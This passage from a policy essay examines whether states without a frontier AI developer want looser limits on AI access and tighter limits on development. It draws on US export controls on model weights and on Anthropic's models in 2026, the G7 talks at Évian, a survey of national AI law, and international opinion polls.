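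The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but not open-weight models. An exception let companies from the United States and certain allied countries send such weights abroad, but not to states under an arms embargo. The control also covered some weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology.

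The framework therefore limited other countries' access in order to limit what they could build, while American developers could train whatever they liked. The divergence hypothesis predicts that states without a frontier developer would choose nearly the reverse. The official text promised that users in the middle group could still develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but the quota counted chips whatever their purpose, so even a country that used its chips only to run existing models could have run out.

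Woodward and Rogoyski report strong criticism of the rule, including from allies in the middle group. The European Union had a particular grievance because ten of its members were on the favoured list and 17, including Poland, were not. The European Commission said it was concerned and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Commission was objecting that Washington had put friendly countries in the wrong group, and it could have done so while fully supporting strict limits on everyone else.

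The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) more cautiously describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. One reason the Commerce Department gave was damage to relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries, so the objections may have had some effect. But the department also wanted American companies to sell more chips. Because the quotas never took effect, no government had to decide how much it would give up for a larger quota.

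### Two models withdrawn worldwide

The second restriction did take effect, within hours. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign from American users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

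Officials apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter itself is unpublished. Tech Policy Press, citing a single source, reports that officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

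Mayer Brown's lawyers found the order novel in several ways. The department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. It had controlled model weights but never a model itself. It based the order partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

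On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which in practice meant American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, its next model would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations, however, and was still discussing foreign partners with the government.

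For the first two weeks, the order worked more like a recall than a limit on access. A hospital in Ohio and a bank in Frankfurt both lost Fable 5, as they would have if the model had failed a mandatory safety test. Access to Mythos 5 did not depend on nationality until 26 June.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. But a government that wants strict limits on building AI presumably also wants someone to be able to withdraw a model that proves dangerous after release, and that withdrawal would be just as sudden. Anthropic itself said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A state that depends on foreign models and wants strict safety rules can consistently ask for such a process, but not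 for a promise that no model will ever be withdrawn.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. So foreigners regained access because the developer accepted more duties.

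Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Officials had no general system for holding back a model they thought dangerous, so they turned to export law. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States could regulate AI better at home. If they are right, states without a frontier developer have a practical reason to support American limits on AI development, because Washington might then need fewer limits on their access. One episode is weak evidence for this, and fear of China would probably keep some access limits in place whatever the rules on development.

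### What governments asked for at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still switched off. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said that delegates had discussed an exemption from the ban with the US commerce secretary. The exemption would give a "limited number" of trusted partners, which could be countries or companies, access to American frontier models.

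Macron led the talks, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he planned to push for European access and met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He based his case on cyber defence. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that he thought keeping such tools from allies was itself a danger, since they needed them to protect their infrastructure. European banks had reason to agree. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries test an earlier version, Mythos Preview, for vulnerabilities, but Rose and colleagues found that no European bank had received Mythos.

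European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States had a common interest in letting people and companies use the best models safely (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, instead blamed "overreliance on certain models". Advice to spread purchases among several suppliers also suits Canada's own developer, Cohere.

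The reaction of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, came closest to fitting the divergence hypothesis. In the speech published by PMIndia, he said that access to frontier models for cyber defence should be "broad and inclusive", because no country is secure online unless all are. He also wanted developers to build in safety from the start, and governments to agree on common standards and tests, as they have for aviation and shipping. That fits India's later position at the UN, where it seemed more open to tests than to a cap on training.

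In his next sentence, Modi said more narrowly that *democratic* nations should have access to such models. That criterion would include India and exclude China, but leave it unclear whether many African and Asian governments qualify.

Most of the others also wanted access for themselves. Macron, von der Leyen and the diplomats around the commerce secretary were negotiating over who would count as trusted, and none of them is on record as asking Washington at Évian to stop controlling model exports. An exemption for Germany does not help Kenya and could leave it relatively worse off, because criminals who find German banks better defended may look for easier targets. The presidents of Kenya and Brazil were guests at the summit, but a scheme for a limited number of partners was unlikely to start with their countries.

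The divergence hypothesis does not distinguish between looser access limits for the states that ask for them and looser limits for everyone. In June 2026 the states with the most influence in Washington mainly sought looser limits for themselves. If such states joined the negotiations over red lines, they might add themselves to the list of trusted buyers and leave the limits unchanged for everyone else.

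On the last day of the summit, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). Chinese open-weight models were already popular in many developing countries as a good compromise between price and performance (Fortune, 2026). Ministries that had downloaded one could still use it after 12 June.

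### What they did next

The European Commission kept negotiating. On 1 July its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos and said that the EU could already use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. A week or so earlier, while the United States was still withholding its best models from them, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

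Regnier set one limit on what the EU would concede, saying its legislation was "not up for negotiation". As the hypothesis predicts, the EU was protecting its own limits on building AI, through the AI Act, while asking for access to American systems. But it isn't clear that Washington had offered Mythos in exchange for weaker rules, so nobody knows how firmly the EU would have held to this position if it had received such an offer.

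Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that G7 leaders also agreed at Évian on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The United States joined this agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the other members would add. Bitter mainly argues that the other members want to cooperate with the United States while becoming less dependent on it. They brought the heads of their own AI companies to the summit. Modi met the chief executive of France's Mistral the day after his speech to discuss partnerships in India.

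British users lost access like everyone else, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Brookings essay recommends a similar exchange of help for access for African researchers. That may still be worthwhile, but the British case suggests that helping a developer provides little protection against a decision by the developer's government.

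### Insurance against another withdrawal

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent states should treat a cut-off as an ordinary national risk, like a loss of energy supplies. They recommend that governments seek standing assurances from the producer: published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies when access fails. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Organisations should store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to that model, because a website that distributes weights can become unavailable as easily as an online model.

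The table sets this advice, with Woodward and Rogoyski's rough costs, beside steps that governments have taken.

| Advice | Indicative cost | Steps in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access, agreed between governments | Not estimated | G7 talks on trusted partners, EU talks on Mythos |
| Computers at home that can run capable models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Britain's public supercomputers, planned EU "gigafactories" |
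| Models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each | India's Sarvam, Saudi Arabia's Arabic models |
| Institutes and staff to test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The UK's AI Security Institute |

Only the first row is clearly a response to the June directive, and it has produced more talks than guarantees. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. Most of the other programmes began earlier. Britain's plan to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 dates from January 2025, and an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, was already tracking national AI projects in April 2026. These programmes show that governments value having some AI of their own, but the reason could be jobs and prestige rather than fear of a cut-off.

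They also show how hard it is to become independent of foreign suppliers. About 70% of the projects in that index have at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion and build four or five sites with around 100,000 chips each, but it will import the chips. One such site in Poland would have used up even a doubled quota under the 2025 framework.

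Open-weight models are the cheapest insurance against losing access, but they also have limits. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3, the Chinese model that British and American testers assessed in July, on at least 64 chips. Most governments could afford that many H100s, which would cost about $2 million. But the cluster would be four times the size that Scher and colleagues would exempt from their proposed treaty, so a ministry that followed Moonshot's advice would have to move its emergency system into a monitored data centre. The ministry could reasonably ask for a guarantee that the monitors would never switch the system off.

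The United States or China could also limit access to open-weight models. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face and others jointly protested after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, perhaps after someone used an open-weight model against Chinese targets.

Satellite navigation gives some idea of what states will pay for a full substitute when they can afford one. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. A substitute is probably harder to build in AI, because a navigation system stays useful for many years while a frontier model falls behind within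 months. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect a single large training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Fortune (2026) found that the directive also made private customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they should rely on American models for anything essential. Their doubts put some pressure on Washington, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. The developers' need for foreign customers may protect access better than a diplomatic promise would, at least for countries with enough customers to matter.

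### Chips in other countries' data centres

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends US chip controls further into other countries. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Previously, a Chinese developer could rent American chips abroad without importing any.

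The rule is aimed at China, but it also hurts the country that hosts the data centre. Operators there may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. Access limits already hurt such a host because it needs imported chips, and losing customers as well would give it a stronger reason to want looser limits. A host that had already turned Chinese business away would lose much less, and might gain if its competitors had not.

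Limits on building AI could produce the same complaint. To obey the November rule, an operator must know who rents its chips and how much computing they use, and an inspector enforcing a cap on training would need much the same records. A host government might object to giving those records to the US Commerce Department but be willing to give them to an international agency. By early December the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, which was too soon to see its effect on investment in the host countries.

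### States that accept limits or impose them

The Emirates accepted US export terms and limits on cooperation with China in return for chips. They also secured a framework for a data-centre campus that could draw five gigawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the country's AI investment since early 2024 at about $148 billion. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is taking a similar approach. Both governments could have bought more from China and chose not to, so they evidently value the best chips more than the freedom to deal with everyone.

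These reactions are strong evidence that access matters to these states, but weaker evidence that they want looser limits in general, since those would also help their neighbours compete with them.

Some states without a frontier developer have also tightened limits on other countries' access to chips or the machines that make them. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences to export certain advanced chip-making machines, which mostly affected China and cost their own companies sales. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for advanced American AI chips that leave or pass through its territory. All three governments accepted the drawbacks of these limits, but they acted under American pressure, or at least knowing what Washington wanted, and might not have chosen them alone. None acted mainly out of fear that criminals or armed groups would misuse AI, the motive that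 would matter most for red lines.

The supplier's motives also make states' objections to these restrictions weaker evidence that they would oppose any limit on access. The United States designed the 2025 framework to preserve its own lead and that of its allies. Tech Policy Press attributes the controls on models at least partly to suspicion that groups in China could use American models to attack American infrastructure. The US government wrote the rules, could change them by letter and exempted its own companies. A French minister might resent these terms and still support a rule that kept the most dangerous models from unvetted users everywhere, if France had helped write it.

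After the June directive, Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, accepted that there would be controls but told Axios that trusted partners should help set them. They would then be "applying similar standards in controlling such technologies" instead of having controls imposed on them. The Emirates might end up joining the suppliers, as Argentina and Brazil did with nuclear exports, and then vote to keep the most capable models from countries it trusts less than Washington trusts the Emirates.

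## Domestic law and public opinion in states without a frontier developer

A state makes a bigger commitment when it requires tests of American models in domestic law than when it calls for them at the UN, because it has to enforce the law and a foreign developer might respond by leaving the market. Domestic law is therefore a useful check on how much these states want limits on building AI.

Schwab and colleagues mapped this law provision by provision in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. They searched statutes, regulations, official guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They included texts that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, and texts that addressed risks specific to such systems. They then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches,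 and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody has examined. They recorded 205 such absences.

The paper found 382 provisions in 101 texts. Only 85 (22%) are in binding law, more than half of them in the EU and Brazil. The other 297 are in guidance, strategies and bills.

Most of the 127 prohibitions limit how AI is used rather than what can be built. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates wrote ten of the capability bans, and its non-binding ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a defined level of capability. One concerns chemical,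 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Testing rules are common but weak. Schwab and colleagues count 136 provisions on testing, of which 90 let organisations assess themselves and six are binding. They conclude that, of the twenty jurisdictions, none outside the EU binds model developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea may be an exception, because they also list an article of its AI law among the binding provisions that apply to model developers.

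| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Binding duty on developers to assess or test models | Pending bill with such duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Yes | Already in force |
| Brazil | 18 | No | Yes, since 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | No | No |
| South Korea | 8 | Yes | Already in force |
| India | 1 | No | No |
| Kenya | 0 | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | 0 | No | Yes |
| South Africa | 0 | No | No |

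South Korea's law comes closest to what the divergence hypothesis predicts. It imposes duties on developers of models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, are state of the art and could do severe harm. No Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026, so for now these duties fall only on foreign developers. Korea may instead have set the threshold this high to spare its own companies. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so European developers can use less compute before its rules apply.

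### Unwilling or unable

Most of these governments may have no binding rules for developers because they don't want limits on building AI. Or they may want such limits but be unable to impose them on companies they neither license nor tax, so they regulate the banks, courts, websites and ministries under their authority. Domestic law would look much the same in both cases.

But if lack of reach were the main reason, the jurisdictions with the largest markets would bind developers and the small ones wouldn't try. The EU fits this prediction. Its AI Office can request information from developers, evaluate their models and order a model withdrawn from the European market, which few companies would willingly give up.

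Japan, the United Kingdom and India fit this pattern less well. All three have large markets and rely on voluntary testing or published methods. The UK has 16 texts on general-purpose AI, more than most of the sample, but its AI Security Institute can test only the models that companies choose to submit. An expert on Canada, which takes a similar approach, told Schwab and colleagues that the Canadian government preferred sector-specific rules because it wanted to commercialise AI. These governments seem to have chosen light rules partly to protect or attract an industry.

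Kenya and Nigeria have much less power over developers, yet they have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would require developers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit independent auditors and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Nigeria's bill of 2025 would also require assessments and provide for accredited auditors, but it contains no outright prohibitions. The bill suggests that the Nigerian vice-president's attack on AI "paranoia" at the UN was a poor guide to what the government would require of developers.

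Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with smaller AI industries regulate more ambitiously, but they don't claim to have shown it. The illustrative model gives a reason to expect this, because strict rules have little downside for a country with no developers to slow down.

Unpassed bills are weak evidence of what these states want, however. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. Chile has a similar bill, but two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Legislators can also propose a strict duty for a company such as OpenAI without having to find out whether it would comply.

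Governments regulate AI where they already have authority. Brazil's binding provisions come from criminal law, its electoral court and the council that oversees its judges. One resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. India's only binding text requires online platforms to report certain illegal material or risk losing legal immunity for what users post. These are sensible rules for courts and platforms, but neither limits what a developer may build.

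A government can also apply more pressure than its laws suggest. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's procurement rules require tests before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. A foreign developer that wanted government contracts would need a system that passed them. A group of governments could use the same method without a treaty if together they bought enough AI to influence what developers made.

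South Africa shows that a state can support mandatory testing of AI models without having relevant laws of its own. Schwab and colleagues found no such law there in any of the four areas, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Five months later, its president signed the leaders' appeal for mandatory testing. A state with few regulators may reasonably prefer that others test models before they reach the country.

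Inability probably explains more in Kenya than in Japan, and unwillingness probably explains less. Domestic law therefore somewhat supports the development-side half of the hypothesis in states with little industry to lose, but counts against it in several states with more.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks safety advocates waste their effort by asking states without a frontier developer to restrain American and Chinese developers. If a European rule became a real burden on a developer, he argues, the company could ask the US government for help, and European governments now have to fear retaliation. He adds that such attempts make AI safety look like a foreign imposition to Americans and use a government's limited influence in Washington for a benefit the whole world would share.

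He thinks these states should concentrate on deployment, meaning how people use AI once it exists. They could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime, prepare their workers and secure a place in the new economy. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that the race these countries can win is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these jurisdictions have already done what Leicht recommends. Most of their rules concern purchasing, public administration, online platforms and banks. Schwab and colleagues see this as a different design for regulation, not a failed attempt to govern models. They also think these states could do more without waiting for a treaty. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others could give their evaluators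 that power by changing their laws.

The reply addresses the charge that these states are wasting their effort on foreign developers. Like Leicht's argument, it leaves open what they would want if they had more influence. Leicht doesn't assume these states are indifferent to what developers build. He allows that they might affect AI development again if they first became stronger. He also thinks countries with important positions in the chip supply chain might try to halt development if AI threatened them badly enough, even though doing so would ruin them economically.

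Leicht wrote before September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies began to call for slower development. If the US government adopted their proposals, foreign governments could support American policy instead of opposing it, and would have less reason to worry about retaliation.

His views on access fit the hypothesis better. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that American developers may serve trusted and domestic customers first, because they fear misuse, imitation and a shortage of computing power. Other countries would still face criminals and competitors who use AI. He argues that even a two-month lag could compound, because in cyber defence or financial trading an AI system fails if it is at all worse than its opponent's.

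Leicht also describes how states limit their own access. He reports that rules in large parts of Europe and East Asia favour domestic models in government purchasing, and he expects this protection to spread and make companies there less competitive. A government might therefore object when Washington withholds a model and still discourage its own ministries from buying it.

### The missing half

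Schwab and colleagues found no purchasing rule that favours domestic suppliers, but they studied only rules meant to reduce risk. They left out policies on computing power, skills, local languages and domestic industry, which they acknowledge many governments find the more pressing half of AI policy. Their results therefore can't show whether these states want looser access limits. They also left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret.

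Adding those policies would only partly fill the gap, because Kenya's parliament can't repeal an American export control. It can increase supply by paying for computers or training engineers, and it can decide what Kenyan ministries buy. A domestic law can show that a government wants more AI, but it is little evidence of whether that government would want other countries' access limits loosened for everybody.

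*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes some of what is missing. It uses "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. By July 2025, 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies. A year earlier, the African Union had adopted a continental strategy that aims to increase AI's benefits, build infrastructure and skills, reduce risks, and encourage cooperation between countries and between governments and companies.

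The African Union's strategy sorts AI risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' water use. System-level risks include bias and privacy breaches. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The fourth group covers threats to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of local knowledge. None of the risks that Okolo and Raji list involves losing control of a frontier model or a model helping someone make a weapon.

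Because unequal access counts as a risk in this strategy, an official who follows it could describe easier access to chips as a safety measure. American officials who defend export controls use "risk" in nearly the opposite sense. Two governments could therefore agree that a treaty should "reduce AI risk" and then ask for contradictory terms.

The strategy is a nonbinding, general development plan, so its omission of frontier risk is weak evidence of how African governments would vote on a training cap. Okolo and Raji present national and regional strategies as a response to rules that rich countries wrote without involving most of the world. They mention critics who think laws copied from Europe wouldn't fit poorer countries' needs or their ability to enforce them.

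### What surveys have asked

Opinion polls could show whether voters would support either half of the hypothesis. The best data for poorer countries come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, along with separate surveys in the United States. Interviewers spoke to people in person in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, South Africa and five other countries. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

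| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| France | 52% | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% |

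Americans and Italians were the most concerned about AI in daily life of the 25 publics surveyed. If that concern led people to want limits on building AI, Americans would want stricter limits than almost anyone else, which is the reverse of what the development half of the hypothesis would suggest. However, the hypothesis is about governments, and worrying about chatbots at school is different from worrying about losing control of a superintelligence.

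Many respondents had little to base an opinion on. Half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI, yet about nine in ten chose one of the three answers. In India, about a quarter gave no answer. People can have sincere feelings about a technology an interviewer has just mentioned, but they may change their minds quickly once they hear more.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own government was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. People outside the United States may want others to share in regulating AI, but Pew's question didn't cover what developers may build.

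The answers may also reflect people's views of countries more than their views of AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned.

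Other surveys have found more favorable views of AI in poorer countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people online in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones, and were more likely to think that its benefits outweighed its risks and that existing regulation was adequate. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

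This is weak evidence against the idea that these publics want tighter limits on building AI. "Regulation" could mean rules for AI developers or rules for a local bank that uses AI, and someone satisfied with the rules for banks may have no opinion about the rules for developers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites surveys by the polling company Ipsos in which the share of respondents who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while 52% said these products made them nervous. The 59% and 52% add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have given both answers.

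People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and China were among the most optimistic about AI. Americans are among the most worried in Pew's survey, so the two countries with frontier developers seem to be near opposite ends of the range. We can therefore infer very little about how a country's people feel from whether it has such a developer.

The Next Web reports that in a survey by the research firm Public First, more than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. That is a demand for independence from foreign suppliers. Easier access to American models wouldn't provide that independence and might even reduce it.

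### Who answers an online survey

The optimistic results from poorer countries come mostly from online surveys. Companies usually recruit respondents from panels of volunteers, who need a device, an affordable connection and enough reading ability to complete a questionnaire. Most adults in rich countries meet these requirements, but those who meet them in poor countries are more likely than other adults to live in cities, and tend to have more schooling and higher incomes. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

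Okolo and Raji put internet use at 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of Africans who are online and 30% of those offline expected AI to do more good than harm. A perfect online survey would report 60%, but the figure for all Africans would be about 41% (0.37 × 60 + 0.63 × 30).

Pollsters try to correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so if a sample has too few rural women, each one counts for more. But the rural women on an online panel all have internet access, so they can't represent those without it very well. Adjusting for education, as the Melbourne researchers did, leaves the same problem.

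In Pew's survey, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and people with less education were generally more concerned. Online samples therefore probably exaggerate enthusiasm in poorer countries. In Pew's interviews, Kenyans and Indians were no more likely than Germans to be mainly excited. The online surveys asked different questions from Pew's, so sampling may explain only part of the difference in results.

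### Two questions nobody has asked

None of these surveys appears to ask whether developers should slow down or stop training more powerful models, or who should be allowed to have the models and chips. A pair of questions could separate the two halves of the hypothesis:

1. Should governments stop companies from training AI systems more powerful than today's until independent experts agree that they are safe, even if this delays new medicines and services?
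2. Should governments restrict which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips and models, even if our country might be refused?

Each question mentions a drawback, because most people will support safety if they don't have to give anything up. The survey should vary the order of the questions and give half of the respondents a different ending to the second question, "if our country could still buy them". If support for restrictions rose sharply with this ending, that would mean people care more about their own country's access than about other countries'.

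The pollster would have to publish how many people gave each combination of answers. If 60% said yes to the first question and 60% said no to the second, the share who wanted both a limit on building and open access could be anything from 20% to 60%, so the two totals alone wouldn't show whether most people agreed with the hypothesis. Because few people in some countries have heard much about AI, interviewers would also need to explain the terms briefly and accept "don't know" as an answer.

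### From public opinion to a treaty position

Even good answers to those questions wouldn't be enough to predict how a government would negotiate. In 2025, 29% of Germans and 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned about AI, but a few months earlier their governments had taken opposite sides on the UN resolution about peaceful uses of technology. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, but the White House rejected international controls.

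Foreign ministries have to consider allies, trade and security, and most voters rarely follow the details of a treaty. Indians have very high trust in their government to regulate AI, which may leave its diplomats free to support or oppose a training cap. Public opinion could matter more after a serious accident, when many people who had never thought about AI would form a view.

Public enthusiasm for AI is also compatible with either treaty position. People who like flying generally want aircraft inspected, and a Nigerian who uses AI every day may want more careful testing by American developers than someone who never expects to use it would. Nigeria's government could cite public enthusiasm as a reason to oppose any delay to new models, or to demand that they be safe before Nigerians get them.
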